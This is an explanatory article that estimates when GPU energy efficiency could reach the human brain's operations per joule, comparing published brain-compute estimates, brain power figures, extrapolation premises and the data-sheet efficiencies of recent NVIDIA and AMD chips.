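# Extrapolating GPU energy efficiency to estimate when hardware could match the human brain

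## The calculation and its premises

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. On most estimates, computer chips need much more power to do a comparable amount of work, but the amount of arithmetic computers perform per unit of energy has grown exponentially since the 1940s. Extending that growth forward gives a year in which chips would match the brain's efficiency. The result depends on the efficiency of the brain, the efficiency of present chips and the rate at which chips improve.

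The calculation estimates the year in which a chip using as much power as the brain could perform as many operations per second as the brain's work requires.

### Units

A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is one joule per second. A brain running at 20 watts uses 20 joules every second, or about half a kilowatt-hour a day. The largest site in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking by the research group Epoch AI, can supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts, the power of about 52 million brains.

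The chips in such data centres are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed them to draw video-game images, which requires doing the same small calculation for many points at once. The US Department of Energy's *Launching a New Class of U.S. Supercomputing* describes how supercomputer builders came to split the work between the general-purpose processor (CPU), which handles complex communication tasks, and the GPU, which does repetitive calculations. Neural networks, the programs behind present AI, consist largely of this kind of arithmetic.

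The usual unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. It is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the machine stores in something like scientific notation, as a set of digits and an exponent. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine performs per second. FLOP per joule, or FLOP/J, is the number it performs per unit of energy, and it is the measure of efficiency that matters here. Makers and rankings often give FLOP/s per watt, which is the same quantity because the seconds cancel:

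(FLOP/s) / (joule/s) = FLOP/joule

*Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) calculates the joules used in one run of a neural network by dividing the FLOP in that run by the chip's FLOP/J. The Nvidia H100, a GPU common in AI data centres, reaches up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). A run of 10^15 FLOP on it therefore uses at least 700 joules.

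That H100 figure is for 16-bit numbers. Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to represent each number, from FP64 (64 bits, about sixteen decimal digits) down to FP4 (four bits, only sixteen possible values). Operations on lower-precision numbers use less energy. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) estimates that each halving of the bits between FP64 and FP4 increases operations per joule by a factor of two to four. A FLOP/J figure given without its precision can therefore mislead by a factor of ten or a hundred.

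Factors of that size are usually given in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.32 doublings. The doubling time, D, is the number of years efficiency takes to double. Some sources give yearly growth instead. Epoch AI's 40% a year, for example, means a doubling about every two years, since 1.4 × 1.4 is 1.96.

### The formula

Start with a brain compute estimate, the FLOP/s that an estimator judges sufficient to perform the tasks the brain performs. Divide it by the brain's power in watts to get the brain target, the FLOP/J that hardware must reach. Divide the brain target by the FLOP/J of present hardware to get the efficiency gap, G. The parity date, T, is then

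T = t0 + D × log2(G)

where t0 is the year of the present hardware and log2(G) is the number of doublings that make up the gap.

The derivation takes four lines. Let E0 be the efficiency in year t0 and B the brain target. If efficiency doubles every D years, then in year t it is

E(t) = E0 × 2^((t − t0)/D)

Parity comes in the year T when E(T) equals B. Dividing both sides by E0 gives

2^((T − t0)/D) = B/E0 = G

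Taking the base-2 logarithm gives (T − t0)/D = log2(G), and rearranging gives the formula.

If the gap G is 32, or 2⁵, hardware needs five doublings to close it. With a doubling time D of two years, that takes ten years, so a calculation that starts in 2026 gives 2036. If the gap is ten times larger, at 320, hardware needs 3.32 more doublings and the wait is a little under seventeen years. If the gap is 32 but the doubling time is three years, the wait is fifteen years. The wait is proportional to D but depends on the logarithm of G, which shrinks the effect of errors in G. If G is below 1, the logarithm is negative and hardware has already reached parity.

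The physicist Lawrence Krauss made this calculation in *What, Me Worry?* (2015). He estimated that a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, while the brain uses about 10 watts. For a fixed rate of operations, the efficiency gap G is the ratio of the two powers, which is about 10^12, or about 40 doublings. Krauss assumed that efficiency doubles every three years, so closing the gap would take about 120 years. This supported the essay's argument that thinking machines would not rival human consciousness soon.

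In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) re-examined these inputs. Krauss had not said how many operations the brain performs, so Sandberg inferred the number from his power figure. At 25 nanojoules for an average computer operation of the time, 10 terawatts implies 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than most published estimates. Sandberg also cites a median estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s and a GPU that used 0.04 nanojoules per FLOP. With those two numbers, the same calculation gives a machine that needs 40 megawatts, which reduces the gap from a trillion to about four million and the number of doublings from 40 to 22. At Sandberg's preferred doubling time of 1.57 years, that would take about 34 years, compared with Krauss's 120.

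### Existence, price and power

The formula estimates only when hardware could match a brain's computing while running on a brain's power. Writers on brain-equivalent hardware have had at least two other dates in mind: when that much computing exists at all, and when it is affordable.

The roboticist Hans Moravec distinguished early on between when hardware matching the human brain would exist and when it would be affordable. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) scaled up from the computing needed to imitate the retina. He concluded that the largest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of a human mind, and that their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough. Such machines now exist by all but the highest estimates of the computing power required. In *New report on how much computational power it takes to match*, which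 summarizes a long investigation for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough. The fastest machine on the November list of the TOP500 (2026), a ranking of supercomputers, is LineShine in Shenzhen, at about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

Moravec did not expect anyone to use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any human can do. The economically important date was when a brain's worth of computing would cost about $1,000, which Moravec's extrapolation put in the 2020s. Price follows a separate trend from energy efficiency, because cheaper manufacturing can increase the FLOP/s a dollar buys without reducing the energy each operation uses. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years across 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021.

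Supercomputers look much worse than the brain on power. LineShine needs about 42.2 megawatts, according to the Associated Press's *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest* (2026). In *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, the US standards institute NIST says the brain performs 10^18 operations per second on 20 watts, while the American supercomputer Frontier needs 20 megawatts, a million times more, for the same rate.

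Whether a machine matches the brain depends on whether they are compared by computing speed, price or power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes Colossus, which the AI company xAI was running in March 2025 with 200,000 AI chips. It could perform 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits, cost about $7 billion in hardware and required about 300 megawatts. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, it had the computing speed of 200,000 brains, or one per chip. Each brain's worth of computing cost $35,000, which is much more than Moravec's $1,000 but less than many annual salaries, and drew 1,500 watts, 75 times as much as a brain. At NIST's figure of 10^18 FLOP/s per brain, the same machine equals only 200 brains, at $35 million and 1.5 megawatts each.

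### Five premises

The formula follows from its assumptions, so any dispute about a parity date is a dispute about one of these:

1. The brain's work can be stated as an operation rate at a known power. The power is the easy half: Krauss used 10 watts and most authors use 20, a difference of one doubling. The rate is much harder. When a reader asked NIST's author where the brain's exaflop came from, the reply gave a range of 10^15 to 10^18 and called the calculations back-of-the-envelope. Nor does the brain literally perform FLOPs. Carlsmith asks instead how many FLOP/s would be sufficient to do the brain's tasks, given the right software, which may be very hard to create. That is a more answerable question, but the answer need not be the least that would do. Sandberg's complaint about the whole genre is that assuming an operation rate and then calculating an energy cost "will give you any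 answer you want".

2. Chip efficiency can be measured in the same operations. Here precision matters, and so does the difference between peak efficiency, which is the maker's maximum FLOP/s per rated watt, and sustained efficiency, which is what a real workload achieves per watt drawn. Chips spend energy moving data as well as calculating with it. If the numbers do not arrive in time, the arithmetic units sit idle, and in the full Open Philanthropy report Carlsmith sets this problem aside by assuming enough memory and bandwidth to keep them busy. Counting operations can also mislead across designs: *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* cites evidence that energy tracks FLOP closely within one neural-network architecture and less closely once architectures are mixed.

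3. Efficiency doubles at a steady rate. Over the long run it has come close. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, put the gain since the ENIAC computer of 1946 at roughly a quadrillion, which is 50 doublings in 77 years. But the average hides a slowdown. AI Impacts' *Electrical efficiency of computing* (2018) gives a doubling time of about 1.5 years up to 2000 and about 2.5 years by 2015. On this point Krauss, who looked only at the preceding decade, seems to have been nearer the going rate than Sandberg, who used the long-run figure. With 2.5 years, the 22 doublings above take 55 years instead of 34.

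4. The trend lasts until parity. Krauss doubted this even while extrapolating, on the ground that 40 more doublings could hardly happen without an essential change in the way computers compute. Moravec had a reply to pessimism of this kind: in the mid-1970s experienced engineers warned that chips were near their end, with details approaching three micrometres, and progress then sped up. Physics does set limits, though. Ho and colleagues modelled the energy that present transistor technology must lose in its switches and wires, and found an even chance that improvement at 16 bits stops before chips are about 200 times as efficient as the H100. That leaves room for seven or eight doublings. A gap of 32 fits under such a ceiling and Krauss's trillion does not, so for a large enough G the formula returns a year that this technology never reaches.

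5. Parity per operation is a match worth having. Sandberg calls it a mistake to assume that a human and a machine need the same energy for the same cognitive task. Sorting a list of a thousand items takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour, because the person does it with machinery that evolved for other things. A machine that needs fewer operations for a task could beat the brain on energy while losing on FLOP/J, and one that needs more could do the reverse. This is one reason to compare joules per finished piece of work, as *More than MACs* (2025) does with joules per word. There is also the objection that the brain's power budget is an arbitrary bar for a machine with a wall socket. A commenter on the essay *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* points out that a brain-like program using 10,000 times the brain's power would still cost less in electricity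 than the local minimum wage. That depends on where one lives, since 200 kilowatts at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour comes to $14 an hour. For the 1,500 watts per brain in the Colossus example it is hardly in doubt: at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 15 cents an hour.

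## How many operations per joule the brain achieves

The target for hardware is the brain's operations per second divided by its power consumption. Physiologists know the power consumption fairly well, although published figures range from about 10 to 25 watts. Estimates of operations per second differ by many orders of magnitude, mostly because researchers disagree about what to count as an operation.

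### Where 20 watts comes from

The usual estimate of the brain's power is 20 watts. An adult body uses about 100 watts, and the estimate assumes that the brain's share of that energy matches its share of the body's oxygen at rest, which is about 20%. Hypertextbook's *Power of a Human Brain* has another version, which converts 2,400 kilocalories of food a day to 116 watts and takes a fifth of that to get 23 watts.

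Some of the lower figures use a different definition of energy. Burning a mole of glucose releases 2,801 kilojoules. Cells use glucose to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their machinery, but the ATP from a mole of glucose can deliver only 1,235 kilojoules. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) uses the smaller number and gets 9.6 watts for the human brain. Including the energy lost as heat raises this to 21.8 watts.

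*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* gives another low figure, 12 watts for a human brain. This probably leaves something out, because the glucose table in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* assigns 249 kilocalories a day, also 12 watts, to the human cerebral cortex alone. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives 15 to 25 watts. The most recent figure, in *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026), is 17.0 watts, based on scans that track the brain's glucose use.

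A GPU's rated power includes everything the chip turns into heat, so the fair comparison is with all the energy the brain uses. That favours the figures from 17 watts upward. The choice matters little, because going from 10 watts to 25 changes the brain target by a factor of only 2.5, or 1.3 doublings. The brain's power also depends little on what it is doing. Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025) reports that the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar's lab reviewed studies of glucose use and blood flow and found that a brain working on a task uses just 5% more energy than a resting one.

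Most of the brain's energy goes to signalling. A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre, the axon, to synapses, its junctions with other neurons. There the spike can release a chemical that slightly raises or lowers the next cell's voltage. Ions cross the cell membrane during this process, and the cell uses ATP to pump them back. BrainFacts' *Ask an Expert* puts signalling at 75% of the total, mostly at synapses.

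Finer breakdowns of the brain's energy use are less settled. In an early budget for rat cortex, described in *Synapses*, spikes accounted for 47%, the currents they set off in receiving cells for 34%, keeping resting cells charged for 13%, and recycling transmitter and handling calcium for 6%. The researchers had extrapolated the energy used per spike from the squid's giant axon, which wastes more sodium than a mammal's axon does, so later researchers revised the split.

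### Computation and communication

Signalling includes a lot of transport, since moving a spike along an axon does not change its content. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) tried to separate transport from computation. They divided the ATP that the cortex uses between computation, in which a neuron combines its inputs, and communication, which covers spikes and the other energy used to reach distant cells. Computation came to about 0.1 watts and communication to about 3.5 watts.

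The split between computation and communication is sensitive to how energy use is classified. A preprint from a year earlier, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), estimated 0.2 watts for computation and a little over 20 times as much for communication. The computation estimate halved between the versions, while the total changed modestly.

An estimate of the brain's operations per joule should use its full 20 watts. Using 0.1 watts instead would raise the brain target 200-fold, or by 7.6 doublings, but that figure covers only the cortex, which holds about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. More importantly, chips also use far more energy to move data than to compute. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3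 nanojoules, some 64,000 times as much, for fetching them from memory. Because a chip's rated power includes the energy used for fetching, the brain's power should include the energy used by its axons.

### The mechanistic method

Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is still the most thorough attempt to estimate how many operations per second the brain performs. It draws on conversations with more than 30 experts and compares four methods. Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates how much arithmetic a model of the brain's cells would need if it kept only what affects the signals that cells send each other. The model can drop or summarize everything else, because a process inside a cell can matter to behaviour only if it changes the signals the cell sends.

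The core of the estimate is two multiplications:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second

10^13 to 10^15 events per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per event = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Older estimates erred most on the firing rate. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several authors used 10 or 100 as the average. The brain's energy use rules out an average of 100. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that 13 would use more than the whole body. His own estimate for the cortex was 0.16. Sandberg puts the upper limit at 3.1 spikes per second; the exact limit depends on how much energy each spike is assumed to use. Electrode recordings suggest higher rates partly because electrodes tend to find active cells. By one estimate,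 more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent.

The low figure of one FLOP per event assumes a simple model of the synapse. A spike either arrives or does not, and an arriving spike shifts the receiving cell's voltage by an amount called the synaptic weight. A computer can represent that with one addition. The high figure of 100 allows for more complicated behavior. For example, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP per spike just to model how a synapse's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds.

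A model must also compute when each neuron fires. This takes roughly as much computation as the synapses do. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation normally updates each neuron at every time-step, a thousand times a second or more, while this estimate counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A simplified neuron model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, which comes to about 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which follow the separate ion currents through the membrane, take 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s in total. Carlsmith thinks this is more than the brain's tasks require and uses it as the high end.

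Learning is a bigger unknown, because neuroscientists do not agree on the rule by which synapses change strength with experience. Carlsmith again allows 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event, partly because training an artificial network by the usual method takes only about twice the computation of running it. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) estimates that, at low firing rates, the chemistry of synaptic change uses 4 to 11% as much energy as synaptic transmission. This is at best suggestive of a modest figure for learning, since a process that uses little energy in a cell can still take a lot of computation to simulate. The brain's other signals, such as hormone-like peptides, are mostly slower and less precisely targeted than spikes. A neuron that releases oxytocin, for example, sends out about one packet every few seconds.

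Nobody has checked an estimate of this kind by building a working model. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, even though computing power was not the obstacle. It is also unclear whether neuroscience's usual methods would reveal which details matter. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried those methods on a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor that engineers understand completely, and did not discover how it processes information.

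### The functional, limit and communication methods

The functional method estimates how much computation a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales that up to the whole brain. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) starts with Moravec's figure of 10^9 calculations per second for the retina. The whole brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second.

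Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, but it also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light, among other things. Neural networks that more fully predict the firing of the retina's output cells seem to need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Two reasonable ways of extrapolating from the retina therefore give whole-brain estimates that do not overlap. The networks may well do much more arithmetic than the task requires, and Carlsmith gives their numbers little weight.

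Another estimate starts from the visual cortex. The image-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognize about ten pictures a second, so matching them takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. If it did nothing but recognize pictures, scaling up to the whole brain would give only 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s. But the visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, and the network sorts pictures into only a thousand categories. How much to add for this is guesswork. Carlsmith concludes only that the mechanistic range is probably not much too low.

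The limit method starts from the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information, the Landauer limit, which is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. At 20 watts, the brain can therefore erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Sandberg used a lower energy per bit and got 1.6 × 10^22, which is 160 billion per second for each neuron or 20 million for each synapse. If every FLOP's worth of brain activity erases at least one bit, the brain's computation in FLOP per second cannot exceed the maximum erasure rate.

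That condition is the weak point because the limit applies to the bits the brain erases, while a FLOP/s estimate concerns the operations a digital computer needs to do the same job. A computer may need many operations to imitate a physical process that erases few bits. Carlsmith also does not consider the method airtight, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the bound.

The communication method counts messages. It uses a supercomputer benchmark called traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a machine can search a huge random network by following every link. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats a spike crossing a synapse as one traversed link. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the brain's rate is 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The best supercomputer of 2014 reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, just above the low end of that range.

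To convert TEPS to FLOP/s, AI Impacts used the ratio in a few supercomputers, about 1.7 billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s. Applied to the brain, that ratio gives roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This estimate starts from the same synapses and firing rates as the mechanistic method, so it is not separate evidence for a high figure. It adds only the ratio, which counts each synaptic event as about 590 FLOP because the sampled machines could do that much arithmetic for each link they could follow. The ratio reflects how engineers balanced arithmetic and communication in those machines, and the brain's balance may be very different. The TEPS figure is more useful as a measure of communication, because it gives a rough minimum for the traffic that a neuron-by-neuron simulation must carry.

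### The brain target

Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He finds the arguments for estimates below the mechanistic range more persuasive than those for estimates above it. He warns that the people he interviewed may have leaned towards low estimates.

Dividing by 20 watts gives the brain target:

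10^15 FLOP/s ÷ 20 W = 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J

The mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s becomes 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP/J. The ends differ by a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If efficiency doubles every two years, that uncertainty alone spreads the estimated date over nearly 27 years.

In *More than MACs*, Wilkie Olin-Ammentorp of Argonne National Laboratory skips the question of what would suffice and simply counts synaptic operations, meaning signals that cross a synapse. The inputs are 86 billion neurons, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, a mean firing rate of 0.7 spikes per second and 20 watts. The average neuron then has between 1,160 and 11,600 synapses. Multiplying by the number of neurons gives back the total number of synapses, so the calculation reduces to

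0.7 × 10^14 ÷ 20 = 3.5 × 10^12 synaptic operations per joule

at the low end and ten times that at the high end, or 3.5 to 35 trillion. Counting each operation as one FLOP puts the top of this range just below Carlsmith's middle value. Some low-precision chips already reach the bottom of it.

Both authors multiply the same synapse counts by similar firing rates, so their agreement is limited evidence that either estimate is right. Energy use provides a more independent check. Sandberg estimates that a spike takes about 10^-10 joules and a synaptic transmission about 10^-14. At 0.7 spikes per second, the spikes of 86 billion neurons would use about 6 of the brain's 20 watts, leaving 14 for everything else. At 10 spikes per second they would use 86 watts, more than the whole brain does. Olin-Ammentorp's figures imply that the brain uses a total of 3 × 10^-14 to 3 × 10^-13 joules per synaptic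 event, which is 3 to 30 times Sandberg's estimate for the transmission alone.

Ralph Merkle reached a similar estimate in 1989 without counting spikes. A signal in an insulated axon jumps between gaps in the insulation, and Merkle estimated that each jump uses 5 × 10^-15 joules. At that rate, ten watts of usable power supports 2 × 10^15 jumps per second. Merkle took this to be roughly the number of synaptic operations per second.

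### Where the estimates of 10^18 and above come from

The exaflop that NIST attributes to the brain and the median that Sandberg cites are both a thousand times Carlsmith's middle value. Part of the difference between such figures comes from assuming firing rates that the brain doesn't have enough energy to sustain. The rest comes from counting synapses differently or including more biological detail.

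The estimate depends most on how operations are counted. A simulation that updates every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, performs 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, which must then be multiplied by the number of FLOP per update. At 0.7 spikes per second, a given synapse receives no spike in more than 99.9% of those steps. Some simulators update neurons at fixed time steps but update a synapse only when a spike reaches it, so the higher count results from one programming method. Matching the brain would require that many updates only if something important happens at synapses between spikes.

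Modeling each synaptic event in more detail has a milder effect on the estimate. Sarpeshkar starts with 240 trillion synapses and 5 spikes per second, or 1.2 × 10^15 events per second. At 50 FLOP per event, including 10 for learning, the total is 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* uses Sarpeshkar's definition and rounds up to at least 10^17, on 15 watts, but cautions against taking the analogy with digital computers literally. Ray Kurzweil assumed a thousand calculations per event to cover interactions inside dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, and arrived at 10^19.

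The best-known high figures come from work on whole brain emulation, the project of copying a particular brain in software. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed at increasing levels of detail. Their estimates were 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of average activity in groups of neurons, 10^18 for a network of individual spiking neurons, 10^25 for a model that includes the cell's metabolism, and 10^43 for one that includes the random behaviour of single molecules. These numbers are rough even by the standards of the subject. Carlsmith points out that the method they used elsewhere would give 10^19 for spiking neurons (10^15 synapses × 10 FLOP per synapse per step × 1,000 steps per second). Emulation also has a stricter aim than matching what the brain can do, because preserving a person's memories may need details that a machine could omit and still do the same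 work.

Actual simulations use fewer synapses than a real brain. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a platform for simulating the whole human brain that ran 15 billion neurons, each with 100 input synapses, on 1,000 GPUs. That makes 1.5 × 10^12 synapses, under 2% of the lowest count for a real brain. Adding synapses raised the computing load, and adding GPUs raised the time they spent exchanging spikes. More recent work has begun to simulate biological energy use as well. The model in *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* estimates the ATP that each simulated neuron would use and tracks how the total changes as synapses strengthen or weaken. If the method works at larger scales, researchers could use it to count synaptic events per joule without relying on a FLOP conversion.

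Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, give a newer estimate that is also above 10^18 FLOPS. They propose that the brain stores and processes information in the repeating firing patterns of small, tightly connected groups of neurons, which they call neural spheres. They simulated such groups, some with only five or ten cells, and extrapolated to 6.24 × 10^18 FLOPS for the whole brain. They cite the figure's compatibility with the Landauer limit as support, but every lower figure is also compatible. The estimate depends on whether real brains use these patterns as a code, which simulations of a few idealized cells cannot establish.

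The most serious argument for a high estimate comes from research on single neurons. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues built a detailed model of one cortical neuron and trained artificial networks to predict its output to the millisecond. This required a seven-layer network, which takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to run, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. When they removed one type of receptor channel, NMDA, from the model neuron, a far smaller network with one hidden layer was enough, so the complexity seems to come from these channels, which are a real feature of the cell.

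Even so, the result is an upper bound. The team expected that smaller networks could work, and they required a precision in voltage and timing that the brain may not need. Carlsmith adds that the computing power needed to predict a system does not measure how much the system can compute. For example, a hurricane cannot do a supercomputer's work, even though predicting one takes a supercomputer. He also describes an anatomical argument that because dendrites form a tree, the places where inputs can interact cannot outnumber the inputs. In his example, a simple neuron that sums 1,000 inputs takes 1,010 FLOP, and one that first processes them in ten separate branches takes 1,120. One expert he consulted did not accept this argument, and it is weaker if a model must recompute every branch at every time-step.

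The table gives the brain target that each estimate implies at 20 watts. The last column gives each target's distance from the middle value, in doublings.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Operations per joule | Doublings from the middle value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic range, low end (Carlsmith) | 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | −6.6 |
| Synaptic count, low end (*More than MACs*) | 7 × 10^13 | 3.5 × 10^12 | −3.8 |
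| Synaptic count, high end (*More than MACs*) | 7 × 10^14 | 3.5 × 10^13 | −0.5 |
| Middle value (Carlsmith) | 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 0 |
| Mechanistic range, high end (Carlsmith) | 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | +6.6 |
| Emulation with spiking neurons | 10^18 | 5 × 10^16 | +10.0 |
| Neural spheres (Ma and Guo) | 6.24 × 10^18 | 3.1 × 10^17 | +12.6 |
| A seven-layer network for every neuron | 2 × 10^21 | 10^20 | +20.9 |

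### Whether a synaptic event is a FLOP

Some authors doubt that a brain has a FLOP/s figure. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* says that assigning one is at least non-trivial and may be a mismeasurement. *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) notes that neuroscientists do not know whether the relevant unit is the cell, the synapse or the single receptor, and that each choice gives a different timescale and count.

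Carlsmith answers that we can sensibly ask how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job as a steel one, even though it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to. Similarly, the brain target is the efficiency at which a computer could do the brain's work with the same power as the brain, if it had suitable software that needed 10^15 FLOP/s.

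This reply keeps the number usable but makes it depend partly on software, since a better program would lower the target without any change in biology. There is reason to expect that the brain's methods can be improved on, because evolution had to produce a brain that grows from cells, fits through a birth canal and runs on food, and could never redesign it from scratch. The counting method may also overstate what the brain computes. A FLOP in a chip consists of many simpler logic operations in transistors, so counting each of those as a FLOP would greatly overstate the chip's FLOP/s. Estimates that start from the brain's smallest parts could contain the same error. However, Paul Christiano, an adviser on Carlsmith's report, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources.

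The synaptic count avoids the hypothetical software, but it treats a synaptic event as a multiplication, which *More than MACs* concedes is "undoubtedly reductive". This understates what a synapse does, because a synapse stores its weight where it uses it, while a chip has to fetch its weights from memory, a step that a FLOP count leaves out. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes in this way. The count also overstates the synapse's work, because a spike doesn't always release the chemical messenger. The probability of release ranges from under 10% to over 90% at different release sites, so many of the counted spikes have no effect on the next cell.

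The precision needed to match the brain's operations helps determine which chip efficiency figure to compare with the target. One study found that the strength of each synapse stores at least 4.7 bits of information, and other estimates are lower. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit operations would be adequate. The natural comparison is therefore with a chip's efficiency at 8 bits or fewer.

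## How many operations per joule GPUs achieve, and the gap to the brain

The newest GPUs on sale in late 2026 have a peak efficiency of about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/J with 16-bit numbers and 2 × 10^13 FLOP/J with 4-bit numbers. The middle brain target of 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J is about 25 times the 16-bit figure and 2.5 times the 4-bit figure. Real workloads achieve less than the peak, and a data centre uses a lot of power outside its GPUs.

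### Calculating FLOP per joule from a data sheet

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers (one teraFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s) and at up to 700 watts. An asterisk marks that speed as one the chip reaches only with sparsity, a method of skipping zeros. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a guide for users of a university computing cluster, explains that the speed without sparsity is half as high. The calculation is therefore

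1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5 teraFLOP/s

989.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s ÷ 700 W = 1.41 × 10^12 FLOP/J

This matches Epoch AI's figure for the chip and means that one operation uses about 0.7 picojoules (0.7 × 10^-12 joules). Overlooking the asterisk would double the calculated number of operations per joule.

Sparsity lets a chip skip multiplications by zero, since the result is always zero. NVIDIA's hardware requires at least two of every four neighbouring values to be zero (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The sparse figure counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had performed them, while the dense figure leaves them out. The dense figure is the better match for the brain estimates, which count a synapse only when a spike reaches it. All efficiencies below are dense unless marked otherwise.

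The same paper explains that a GPU's arithmetic units multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total in one step, which makers count as two FLOP. The H100 therefore performs about 7 × 10^11 multiply-adds per joule. The synaptic count in *More than MACs* treated each synaptic event as one FLOP. If each event is instead a multiply-add, the gap is twice as large, and closing it takes one more doubling of efficiency.

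Finally, the headline speeds apply only to matrix multiplication. Since 2017 NVIDIA's GPUs have contained Tensor Cores, units that multiply small grids of numbers. Each first-generation Tensor Core performed 64 multiply-adds per clock cycle, while an ordinary core performs one. AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in GPUs, lists its newest chip, the MI455X, at 5 petaFLOP/s (5 × 10^15 FLOP/s) for 16-bit matrix operations and 0.315 petaFLOP/s for other 16-bit operations, a factor of 16 on the same chip at the same precision. Neural networks made of large matrix multiplications can use the faster units, but a simulation that follows individual spikes through an irregular web of connections mostly can't.

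### The newest chips

NVIDIA's successors to the H100 are Blackwell (the B200), Blackwell Ultra (the B300) and Rubin, which NVIDIA says is in full production. The table gives the peak efficiency of these chips and of AMD's two latest chips, in units of 10^12 FLOP/J.

| Chip | Power per chip | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
| NVIDIA B200 | 1,000 W | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
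| NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra | 1,400 W | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 1,800 W | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| NVIDIA Rubin, higher power | 2,300 W | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 |
| AMD MI355X | 1,400 W | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
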